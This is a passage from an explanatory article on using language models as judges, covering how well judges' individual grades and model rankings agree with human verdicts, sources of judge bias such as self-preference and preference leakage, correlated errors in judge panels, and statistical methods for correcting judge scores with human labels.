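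Robinson concluded that researchers can't use correlations between groups as substitutes for correlations between individuals. By the same reasoning, a leaderboard's correlation with the Arena doesn't show that the judge's individual grades are accurate. The leaderboard is still useful to someone choosing a chatbot, who wants to know how it performs on average.

### Machine translation

Machine translation researchers routinely measure the two levels separately. They call the item level the "segment level", because each item is a short passage, often a single sentence, and the model level the "system level".

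In *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*, Kocmi and Federmann (2023) had GPT-4 grade translations from 0 to 100, one segment at a time. The data covered English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English, with about 2,000 sentences per language pair. Professional annotators had marked the errors in the translations. The table compares GPT-4 with BLEU, an older method that counts words and phrases shared with a reference translation, and MetricX XXL, the best evaluator in the 2022 competition that supplied the data.

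| Evaluator | Pairs of systems in the human order | Kendall's tau on segments, by language pair |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with a reference translation | 89.8% | 0.36, 0.36, 0.38 |
| GPT-4, without one | 87.6% | 0.31, 0.40, 0.41 |
| MetricX XXL | 85.0% | 0.36, 0.42, 0.43 |
| BLEU | 70.8% | 0.17, 0.14, 0.14 |

GPT-4 ranked nearly 90% of the pairs of systems correctly, although its grades for individual segments agreed only moderately with human grades. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.36 would mean that 68% of pairs were in the right order.

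GPT-4's grades were also tightly clustered. Without a reference translation, about 60% of them were exactly 95, yet no two systems had the same average. An average can distinguish systems whose individual grades mostly tie, because it reflects how often each system gets less than the usual grade. Suppose a judge uses only 95 and 80, and gives a 95 to 65% of one system's sentences and 60% of another's. The averages are 89.75 and 89.00. This gap is about 3.3 standard errors with 2,000 sentences per system but only about 0.7 with 80, so clustered grades need a large test set.

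In Kocmi and Federmann's experiment, GPT-4 ranked 91.2% of pairs correctly when it had a reference translation and graded from one to five stars, slightly more than with the 100-point scale. But averaging can't help a judge whose grades contain almost no information. Two small GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, ranked between 35% and 62% of pairs correctly, depending on the prompt, where guessing would get 50%.

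The difference between system-level and segment-level results persisted in 2025. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared evaluators on 16 language pairs. Those based on large language models ranked systems best, but three older methods that use reference translations did better on individual segments. One of these was chrF, which only compares short sequences of characters. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and don't have a full explanation. The 2026 competition again scored the two levels separately, as *Hy-MT3* (2026) describes.

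Many individual scores may change with almost no effect on the ranking. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) added a document-wide consistency check to a language-model evaluator. This changed 10.1% of 26,885 scores, but no two systems swapped places. Consistency errors are rare, so a small effect was likely. The experiment had no human grades, so it shows that the ranking was stable but not whether it was accurate.

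Questions with known answers provide similar evidence. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) tested judges on mathematics and found that they ranked models consistently by ability, but it advises against relying fully on individual verdicts. *Judging the Judges: Evaluating Alignment and Vulnerabilities in LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a different paper from Soumik's, tested a program that only checks whether an answer contains the reference answer's words. The program ranked models about as well as GPT-4 Turbo did, but it agreed with people much less often on individual answers. It presumably rejects many correct answers with unusual wording, but if it does so about equally often for every model, these errors barely affect the ranking.

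### Why the best grader may not be the best ranker

MetricX XXL agreed with people better than GPT-4 did on individual segments in two of the three language pairs, but GPT-4 was better at ranking systems. Gao and colleagues found a similar mismatch among judges of chatbots. Separating random error from bias offers an explanation, since random error affects single grades a lot and averages very little, while bias affects both equally.

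Suppose two judges grade two chatbots whose true averages differ by 0.4 points. The first judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 3 points, and it has no bias. The second judge's errors have a standard deviation of only 1 point, but it is biased by 0.5 points toward the weaker chatbot. The second judge's individual grades are usually much closer to the truth. Yet over 160 grades per chatbot, the first judge ranks the chatbots correctly 88% of the time and the second only 19% of the time. More questions would raise the first judge's percentage and lower the second's.

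### What a good ranking doesn't justify

Averaging doesn't make any single grade more reliable. With a random error of 2 points, an answer graded 7 could plausibly deserve anything from a 3 to a 10, even if the judge has no shift or lean.

A good ranking doesn't justify a pass mark either. The common shift cancels only when both numbers come from the same judge, so it remains in full when an average is compared with a fixed pass mark. Suppose a company required an average of 3.5 on MindEval. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rank the five chatbots identically, but four would pass with Llama as judge, and only Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself would pass with Claude as judge.

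The size of the gap between two models' scores is also unreliable. On MindEval, the first chatbot leads the second by 0.16 points with Llama as judge, 0.29 with GPT-5.2, 0.77 with Gemini and 1.45 with Claude, which was itself one of the two chatbots. Judges can also make gaps too small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested judges that marked other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer if it made the same mistake, and rejects a right answer if its own answer was wrong. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones, which narrows the gap between their scores.

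Wrong distances between grades can reverse a ranking of chatbots even when the judge puts every answer in the right order. Suppose chatbot P's two answers both deserve a 7, while chatbot Q's deserve a 10 and a 3. P has the higher average, 7 against 6.5. A judge that is too generous to bad answers might raise the 3 to a 7 and the 7s to 8s, but leave the 10 unchanged. Q would then lead by 8.5 to 8. This generosity in effect favours any chatbot that sometimes fails badly, even though the judge makes no random errors and has no preference for Q's style.

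## When averaging fails

The case for averaging depends on a judge's biases being smaller than the real differences between chatbots, which is true of some judges but not others. Before running the main part of their 2026 experiment, Han and Kim predicted that model judges would often disagree with voters about individual battles but still rank the chatbots much as voters did. Only two of their five judges ranked them that way.

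### Five judges and 4,000 battles

Han and Kim used Arena battles from April to July 2025 in which the voter had chosen a winner. They selected nine chatbots, which met in 33 of the 36 possible pairs, and had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge 4,000 battles in both answer orders. If a judge's two verdicts contradicted each other, the battle again counted as a tie. The human ranking and the judges' rankings came from the same questions and answers. Most comparisons with the Arena lack this advantage because the benchmark has its own questions.

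The registered prediction was a median kappa below 0.6 and a median Kendall's tau above 0.8. The median kappa was 0.22, but the median tau was only 0.67.

| Source of verdicts | Kappa with votes | Tau with human ranking | Reversed pairs, of 36 | Settled with 25 battles, of 23 | Never settled, of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 | 22 | 1 |
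| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 | 3 | 16 |
| Human votes | – | – | – | 15 | 0 |

The last two columns cover the 23 pairs in which one chatbot won at least 60% of the human votes. For each pair, Han and Kim repeatedly drew 25, 50 or 100 battles at random and checked whether the verdicts favoured the voters' choice in at least 95% of the draws. A pair counts as never settled if it failed this test even with 100 battles.

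With 25 battles, Flash-Lite and Haiku reproduced the voters' preference on 22 of the 23 pairs, while human votes needed 50 or more battles on eight pairs. This is consistent with a judge that picks the popular answer more reliably than a single voter does. For Opus, Sonnet and Luna, the win rate on many pairs either favored the model voters liked less or was very close to 50%, and larger samples seldom helped.

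Consistency was a poor way to decide which judge to trust. When the answers swapped places, Opus was the most consistent of the five judges, at 89.4%, compared with 83.0% for Haiku.

Developers without human votes often check a result by repeating it with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairs for which the human preference was statistically significant. Haiku and Flash-Lite each picked the voters' favourite in 22 of them and made the same mistake on the other, so checking one against the other would not have caught the error. Luna reached a significant result on 14 pairs and was right on seven. Haiku confirmed eight of those results, including all seven correct ones, so keeping only the confirmed results removed most of Luna's errors but left 15 of the 23 pairs without a result.

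### Which companies' chatbots the judges favoured

Han and Kim also measured how much more often each judge favoured a company's chatbots than voters did. The table gives the difference in percentage points. The last row is calculated from the others.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
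| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |
| Average of the five | +4.1 | +6.8 | +2.7 | −12.2 | −12.0 |

Some of these differences can arise without favouritism. Voters ranked the Google and OpenAI chatbots in the top four, Alibaba's and Mistral's fifth and sixth, and Anthropic's three last. A judge that picks the popular answer more reliably than a single voter does widens these gaps, raising Google's and OpenAI's scores and lowering Anthropic's. Haiku and Flash-Lite both show this pattern. Flash-Lite's 15.5 points for Google, its maker, are therefore weak evidence of self-preference, especially since Haiku, an Anthropic model, has almost the same profile.

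Random errors have the opposite effect, because they pull every win rate towards 50% and so help the chatbots that voters like least. This may explain part of Luna's 24.5-point lean towards Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why Luna also marked down the two chatbots in the middle of the ranking. If voters were evenly split between two chatbots, a lean of 24.5 points would raise the favoured one's win rate to 74.5%, equivalent to a lead of 186 Elo points.

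Opus and Sonnet favoured chatbots from both the top and the bottom of the voters' ranking, which neither exaggeration nor random error would produce. They moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. The judges' preferences seem to really differ from the voters', though not necessarily for the worse.

The study ranked only nine chatbots, so each judge's tau was within the range that random disagreement at the same rate could produce. The rankings alone therefore don't prove that the errors were systematic. The differences by company are better evidence because each rests on 870 to 2,163 battles, though each battle had only one vote. Luna ran with reasoning turned off, while Opus and Sonnet used some reasoning, so its poor results may come from this setting. Han and Kim also dropped a sixth judge after seeing the results for the three Anthropic models, for what they describe as a logistical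 reason.

Changing the judge doesn't always change the ranking. *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on research tasks, had a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model mark the same 9,874 checklist items as pass or fail. They agreed on 92.8% of the items, and their rankings of the agents had a Spearman correlation of 0.96. In 648 of the 715 disagreements, Qwen passed an item that DeepSeek failed. The judges therefore differed mostly in general leniency, which tends to raise scores for all agents without changing their order much. A checklist item also leaves less room for taste than an overall preference. The study had no human labels, so both judges could be making the same errors.

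### JuStRank's 48 judges

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested far more judges and chatbots. They collected the answers of 63 chatbots to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts and scored every answer with 48 judge set-ups, about 1.5 million scores in all. Eight of the judges were reward models, which developers train on human choices to predict which answer people will prefer. The other 40 were ten language models, each used in four ways:

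- giving a grade from 0 to 100;
- choosing one of five labels from "Very Bad" to "Very Good";
- answering whether the response is good, with the probability of "yes" as the score;
- comparing the answer with one from an early version of GPT-4.

The best set-up, Qwen2.5-72B with the five labels, reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83 with the Arena's ranking for difficult English prompts. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, as did GPT-4o. These taus are much higher than most in Han and Kim's study, but the 63 chatbots covered a wider range of ability.

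Numeric grades and labels produced better rankings than comparisons with the GPT-4 answers did, except when GPT-4o was the judge. Here too, grading did at least as well as comparing once there were enough answers to average.

Gera and colleagues then compared the judges' ranking performance with their accuracy on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers. The judges that were best at choosing weren't always the best at ranking. The comparison is imperfect because the judging prompts differed slightly and some developers may have tuned their reward models to RewardBench.

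Two properties of the judges help to explain the difference. Gera and colleagues call a judge decisive if it exaggerates the gaps that people see. When people preferred one chatbot about 80% of the time, for example, Llama-3.1-405B usually preferred it more than 90% of the time. After correcting for decisiveness, they defined a judge's bias towards a chatbot as the average difference between its win rates with the judge and with people:

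$$B_m = \text{average over opponents } k \text{ of } \left(W^{\text{judge}}_{m,k} - W^{\text{people}}_{m,k}\right)$$

Here $W_{m,k}$ is chatbot $m$'s win rate against chatbot $k$. The standard deviation of $B_m$ across all chatbots measures how unevenly the judge treats them.

Judges ranked the chatbots better when they were more decisive (a correlation of 0.55 with tau) and worse when they treated the chatbots more unevenly (−0.56). The two properties are almost unrelated, and together they account for about 58% of the variation in tau. A test of single choices counts a judge's errors without checking which chatbots those errors favour, so it can miss uneven treatment entirely.

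Many of the judges shared the same biases. Most favoured Athene-70B, often ranking it first. They marked down the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Some judges favoured the chatbot built on their own underlying model, but Gera and colleagues found no consistent pattern of self-preference.

### How an accurate judge can reverse a ranking

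*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a fairly accurate judge can put models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right and marks other models by comparing their answers with its own. Model A gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, while Model B gets those 80 right plus 15 more. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and the mistakes it shares with each model right, so it gives A 95 and B 85, when their true scores are 85 and 95.

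| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85 | 95 |
| Correct answers that match the judge's | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers that match the judge's | 15 | 5 |
| Score from the judge | 95 | 85 |

A model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. If this puts a better model below a worse one, adding questions only makes the wrong order more certain. To illustrate, Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4's MMLU answers, 84% of them right, to mark Claude Sonnet and a set of invented models that were strictly better than it. In a more realistic test, they used Llama-3-70B's answers to mark ten leading models. This scrambled the order but didn't fully reverse it, because real models don't get exactly the same questions right.

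They also calculate how little an agreement rate guarantees. If a judge's verdicts are right in a share $r$ of cases, its estimate of a model's score can still be too high or too low by $1-r$. In the worst case, the order of two models is safe only if their true scores differ by more than

$$2(1-r)$$

If all of a judge's errors favored the same model, a judge with 85% agreement could misstate the gap between two models' win rates by 30 percentage points. Leading models often differ by only one or two points, so ranking them reliably in this worst case would require agreement of 99% or more. Real judges' errors are rarely that one-sided, but the agreement rate alone doesn't measure how one-sided they are.

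Averaging works better if a judge treats all models alike. Suppose it accepts a share $p$ of every model's right answers and a share $u$ of every model's wrong answers. A model that is right in a share $b$ of cases then gets an average score of

$$u + (p-u)\,b$$

As long as $p$ is greater than $u$, better models get higher scores, even if the judge makes many mistakes. The ranking failed in the example above because the judge accepted 94% of A's right answers but only 84% of B's.

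According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), treating chatbots alike is enough to identify the right ranking when answers can get only two scores, but not when they can get three or more. For example, the judge in the previous section that was too generous to bad answers treated both chatbots alike but still ranked them in the wrong order.

### Length and formatting

A judge that overrates long answers will overrate the same chatbots on question after question, because some chatbots consistently write more than others. Telling a chatbot to write in detail instead of concisely nearly tripled its win rate on the original AlpacaEval. A judge that favours headings and bullet points will likewise overrate chatbots that regularly use them.

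People may also prefer longer answers, though, and then the judge is right to reward them. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine models answer 596 prompts and grade one another's answers, and trained raters graded the same answers. The models gave longer answers higher grades, but this association practically disappeared after accounting for the human grades. These were ordinary answers, whereas AlpacaEval's results show what can happen when a chatbot writes at length to score better with the judge.

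Benchmark developers now often correct for style. *Behind Aggregate Scores* notes that Arena-Hard's documentation lists Gemini 2.5 with style control as its official judge. Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, and it can correct only for the features its designers included.

### A judge's own answers and those of related models

To separate self-preference from quality, *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers. Two answers counted as equal if their average grades differed by at most 0.25 out of 10. Each of the twenty models then judged pairs that included its own answer and pairs that didn't, with each pair shown in both orders. The measure of self-preference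 is how often a model chose its own answer in both orders, minus how often it chose a given answer from another model in both orders.

The differences ranged from +31 percentage points for the Chinese company Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −23 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LongCat chose its own answer in 74% of its pairs, while it chose a given answer by another model in 43%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured others'.

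The main weakness is that two other models decided which answers were equal. The two models' grades had a Spearman correlation of only 0.66. In a check on difficult cases, people agreed 79.8% of the time with the classification of pairs as equal or unequal. If the two models underrated LongCat's style, some of LongCat's apparent bias would be reasonable disagreement with them.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human grades as the standard instead. For each judge, they estimated how much higher it graded its own answers than other models' answers that humans had graded the same. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B marked its own down. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from the same company, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

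Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were about 0.02 apart on a scale where most scores were between 0.9 and 1, and the judges' self-preference was of similar size. So either judge could rank itself above the other because of this bias, though the bias would hardly matter in a comparison between a strong chatbot and a weak one.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies greatly overstated self-preference. A model that gets a hard question wrong is often a poor judge of other answers to it, so it may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which is better. Many studies count this as self-preference. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge chose that answer just as often, self-preference wasn't the reason for its original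 choice.

This test was applied to four earlier studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and after correcting for it, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own worse answers an average probability of 37.6% of being better, but only 4.9 percentage points of that remained after the correction. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points remained, so some judges do seem to favour their own answers.

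The distinction matters for rankings because real self-preference doesn't average out, unlike guesses on hard questions. The 89.6% may not apply to current judges. Most of the models Roytburg and colleagues tested are older than those in Yang and colleagues' study, which also had a baseline without the judge's own answers and still found large effects in some models.

### Models trained on a judge's answers

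A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. They called these copies students, and had the three original models judge them on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

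Their leakage score is the amount by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with both teachers, divided by that average. They average this over the two students in a pair. If a student's average win rate is 50%, a leakage score of 23.6% means it wins 61.8% with its own teacher as judge and 38.2% with the other.

| Teachers compared | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
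|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores for GPT-4o and Llama could hide bias, because the score compares the two teachers only with each other. If both preferred the same style, each would favour both students and the bias would cancel out. Both large scores involve Gemini, whose preferences may simply have been the most distinctive.

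The bias weakened as the judge became less closely related to the student's teacher. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the bias score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were closely related models from the same companies, and to 2.8% when they were older relatives. The bias also depended on the training method. The score was 5.2% when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers and the students learned from those choices. Mixing in other training data gradually reduced the bias, but there was no safe threshold.

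Much of the bias came through style. In a separate test, another model rewrote the students' answers without changing their meaning. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when the rewrite neutralized style, 9.8% when it neutralized formatting and 11.2% when it changed only the wording. A judge can favour a familiar style without being able to identify its source. The teachers could not reliably pick out their own students' answers, although a small classifier trained for the task told the three students apart 82.4% of the time.

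This bias is hard for outsiders to detect because few developers disclose which models' answers they trained on. If a company trains a chatbot on one judge's answers and reports its win rate with the same judge, part of the apparent improvement may come from imitating the judge.

### Panels of judges

Some of Han and Kim's five judges strongly favored Anthropic's chatbots and others strongly marked them down, so averaging the scores left a lean of only 4 points. But all five marked down the Mistral and Alibaba chatbots, so the average still had a lean of 12 points against each. A majority vote of the five reached a tau of 0.78 with the human ranking, better than the median judge but worse than Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

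*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven companies answered three sets of 1,000 short reasoning questions. In two of the sets, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority answer served as the standard. The models also judged 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench.

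Kohli calculated the panel's number of effective votes as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

Here $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only $1/0.391$, or about 2.6.

| Test | Effective votes | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Expected if errors were independent |
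|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the gap between the majority and the best single judge was within the noise. The majority did worse than the best judge on the other three tests. Shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall on MNLI. When all nine judges agreed on an MNLI answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Shared errors may partly explain why Arena's unanimous panels matched only 60.6% of votes.

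Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average error correlation was 0.39 between companies and about 0.44 within one. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average to 0.46. Weighting the judges by their accuracy, or using an established method that estimates each judge's error rates, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority's accuracy and that of independent judges.

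Panels can still be useful despite these results. A developer without human labels can't tell which judge is best, and a panel at least avoids relying on the worst one alone. A panel can also dilute a preference that only one member has. When Yin and colleagues used Llama-3-70B as the only judge, it ranked itself and a related Llama model first and second, while the ranking from many judges was much closer to the Arena's. Kohli's tests also measured errors on single questions and didn't rank chatbots. For a ranking, the main concern is whether the judges favour the same chatbots, as they did in JuStRank with Athene-70B.

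### How many human labels a judge can save

If a developer has human labels for some of a model's answers, they can be used to estimate and remove the judge's bias. Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels the judge can save in this way. They assume that each answer is either right or wrong, that the people's verdicts are the standard and that the developer labels a random sample. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, the best unbiased estimate from $n$ human labels is no more precise than an estimate from

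$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

human labels without the judge. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on that model's answers. Dorner and colleagues then show that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge's verdicts are wrong at least as often as the model's answers are, but no more than half the time. The judge can therefore at most double the value of the human labels.

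Suppose, for example, that a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 10 mistakes. In the best case, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Then $\rho^2$ is 0.44, and each human label used with the judge is worth 1.8 labels used without it. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels still needs about 560.

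A judge can agree with people often and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers at random, the judge agrees with people on 90.5% of answers and has no bias on average, but its verdicts are unrelated to whether an answer is right.

The formula also applies to pairwise comparisons. If two chatbots are evenly matched, and the judge agrees with people with probability $a$ and errs equally often in both directions, then $\rho$ is $2a-1$. At 85% agreement, the judge makes each human label as useful as up to 1.96 labels without it. At 70%, which GPT-4 reached on close contests in MT-Bench, the figure is at most 1.19. Dorner and colleagues calculated this figure for each of the six chatbots in the MT-Bench experiment, with GPT-4 as judge, and found it was always below 2.

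The saving can be larger when the judge is better at judging than the model is at answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can be as useful as having up to four times as many labels. This is plausible for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialized evaluator. On MMLU, with yes-or-no verdicts, this factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead raised the factor somewhat, but it stayed below 2 when Llama-3.1-405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. The same limit of 2 applies to crowd workers whose majority verdict is less accurate than the model they judge.

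## Correcting a judge's scores with human labels

Developers can correct some of a judge's faults without changing the judge, as long as its output contains the information they need. If a judge grades every answer two points too high, subtracting two points fixes the grades. But if it gives both a correct proof and a flawed one an 8, no arithmetic on those scores can show which proof is correct. That information has to come from inside the judge or from people.

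### Remapping grades to the human scale

Quantile matching replaces each of the judge's grades with the human grade at the same position in the distribution. If 30% of the judge's grades are 3 or lower, and 30% of people's grades are 2 or lower, a 3 from the judge becomes a 2. In symbols,

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

Here $F_J(j)$ is the share of the judge's grades that are $j$ or lower, and $F_H^{-1}$ gives the lowest grade for which the share of human grades at or below it is at least as large. In this invented example, a judge and people graded the same 100 answers from 1 to 5.

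| Grade | Judge gave it to | Judge, this grade or lower | People gave it to | People, this grade or lower | Judge's grade becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 25 | 85 | 3 |
| 5 | 40 | 100 | 15 | 100 | 5 |

The mapping lowers the judge's average from 4.0 to 3.4, while the human average is 3.15. The remaining 0.25 of error comes from the 40 answers that the judge graded 5. If the judge's order is right, 25 of them deserve a 4 and 15 deserve a 5, but the mapping gives all 40 the same grade. Changing that grade to 4.375 would correct the average but still not separate the 4s from the 5s.

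Any mapping that uses only the judge's grade and preserves order cannot break ties, because two answers with the same grade get the same new grade. If the judge graded a wrong answer above a right one, the mapping can only keep that order or give both answers the same grade.

*Quantiles, Not Points* tested quantile matching on five datasets with human grades from 1 to 5, using GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller models as judges. On answers held back for testing, quantile matching reduced the typical error from about 0.77 points to 0.53 and raised exact matches with human grades from about 42% to 55%. The median Spearman correlation with human grades stayed at 0.494.

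Correcting a judge's scores doesn't take many human labels. Across the methods that learn from labels gradually, stopping after 100 labels typically left the error about 9% above the lowest that the same run reached, and stopping after 200 left it 5 to 6% above. But on one dataset, BiGGen Bench, no method worked well with any number of labels. Each of its questions has its own rubric, so a 4 on one question doesn't mean the same as a 4 on another, and a single mapping can't fit them all. MT-Bench might have the same problem, since it includes both poems and proofs.

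Quantile matching uses only the two distributions and ignores which human grade belongs to which answer, a weakness the table doesn't show. If a judge's grades were random but had the same distribution as people's, it would leave them unchanged. Matching the distributions therefore doesn't guarantee calibration. Isotonic regression aims for calibration directly by finding the order-preserving mapping that comes closest to the paired human grades. This turns each of the judge's grades into roughly the average human grade of the answers that received it. If the judge is weak, these averages are all near the middle of the scale. In the same tests, isotonic regression had a typical error of 0.57, and the distribution of its grades was further from the human one than that of the raw grades.

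*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) shows that a low average bias after correction can be weak evidence that a judge's scores are useful. Isotonic regression reduced the judges' average bias relative to workers' ratings to 0.003 or less, but giving every item the same grade, without using the judge, did about as well. The judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in the workers' ratings.

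Remapping never reverses the order of two answers, but it can reverse the order of two chatbots. In the earlier example of a judge that was too generous to bad answers, chatbot Q led the better chatbot P by 8.5 to 8. Changing each 8 to a 7 and each 7 to a 3 puts P ahead by 7 to 6.5. Remapping can therefore correct a leaderboard if the judge ranked the answers correctly but got the gaps between their scores wrong.

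Developers can also use human labels as examples before the judge grades anything. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) did this mainly with small programs that grade search results. Sixteen labelled examples per topic raised chance-corrected agreement with human assessors by 0.10 to 0.17, and more than half of that gain came from the first four, one for each grade. This is probably because written guidelines don't specify exactly where the assessors set the boundary between two grades, and one example of each grade shows much of this. The examples also helped ordinary model judges, though these judges still graded too high on one of the test collections.

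### Reading the judge's probabilities

A judge's printed grade leaves out some of what the model computed. Before a language model prints a grade, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, including each number on the scale. Girrbach and colleagues ask the judge to reply with a number only, then read these probabilities and take their mean:

$$S = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k \, p(k)$$

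Here $p(k)$ is the probability of grade $k$. Suppose the judge gives one answer a 30% chance of a 7, 60% of an 8 and 10% of a 9. For another answer, the chances are 10%, 50% and 40%. The most likely grade is 8 for both, but the means are 7.8 and 8.3, so using the mean breaks the tie without any human labels.

In tests on pairs of answers, Girrbach and colleagues found that these means identified the preferred answer at least as often as ordinary grades did, with an average gain of up to 5 percentage points. That gain is over a baseline that broke ties between ordinary grades at random and so got credit for half of them. On single answers, the means and the ordinary grades had similar correlations with human or GPT-4 grades, about 0.6 for the strongest judges. This difference makes sense, because half a point can decide between two similar answers but hardly affects a correlation over the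 whole scale.

Some judges' probabilities are too poor to use. Qwen3 14B's were badly calibrated, and Prometheus, a model trained specifically to judge, did not follow the instruction to reply with only a number. For these judges, Girrbach and colleagues trained a small linear model to predict quality from the judge's internal activations. This recovered much of the missing information but requires labelled examples.

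Taking the mean makes grades finer but not more accurate on average. If the judge is almost certain that a poor answer deserves a 9, the mean will be close to 9. It therefore makes sense to use the probabilities first and remap afterwards. In the example with 40 answers graded 5, finer grades might separate the better ones from the rest, and quantile matching could then turn the lower 25 into 4s. But when *Quantiles, Not Points* combined the two methods, the distribution of grades came only slightly closer to the human one and the typical error stayed at 0.53. Developers who can't see a judge's probabilities can average repeated grades instead, but this helped Landesberg's GPT-5 judge only a little.

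### Correcting an average with a few human labels

To find out how good a chatbot is on average, a developer doesn't need to correct each grade. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method introduced in 2023, combines a judge's grades for many answers with human grades for a few. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \bar h + \lambda\,(\bar j_{\text{rest}} - \bar j_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average human grade on the labelled answers, $\bar j_{\text{labelled}}$ is the judge's average on those same answers, and $\bar j_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on the others. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the judge's grades count.

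Suppose people grade 50 randomly chosen answers from a chatbot, and their grades average 6.4. The judge's grades average 7.9 on the same 50 answers and 8.1 on 1,000 others. The judge's grades on the 50 answers are 1.5 points too high on average, so with $\lambda = 1$ the estimate for the chatbot is 8.1 minus 1.5, or 6.6. This is slightly higher than the human average because the judge's grades suggest that the 50 labelled answers happened to be a little worse than the rest. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the estimate is 6.5, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is 6.4, the human average.

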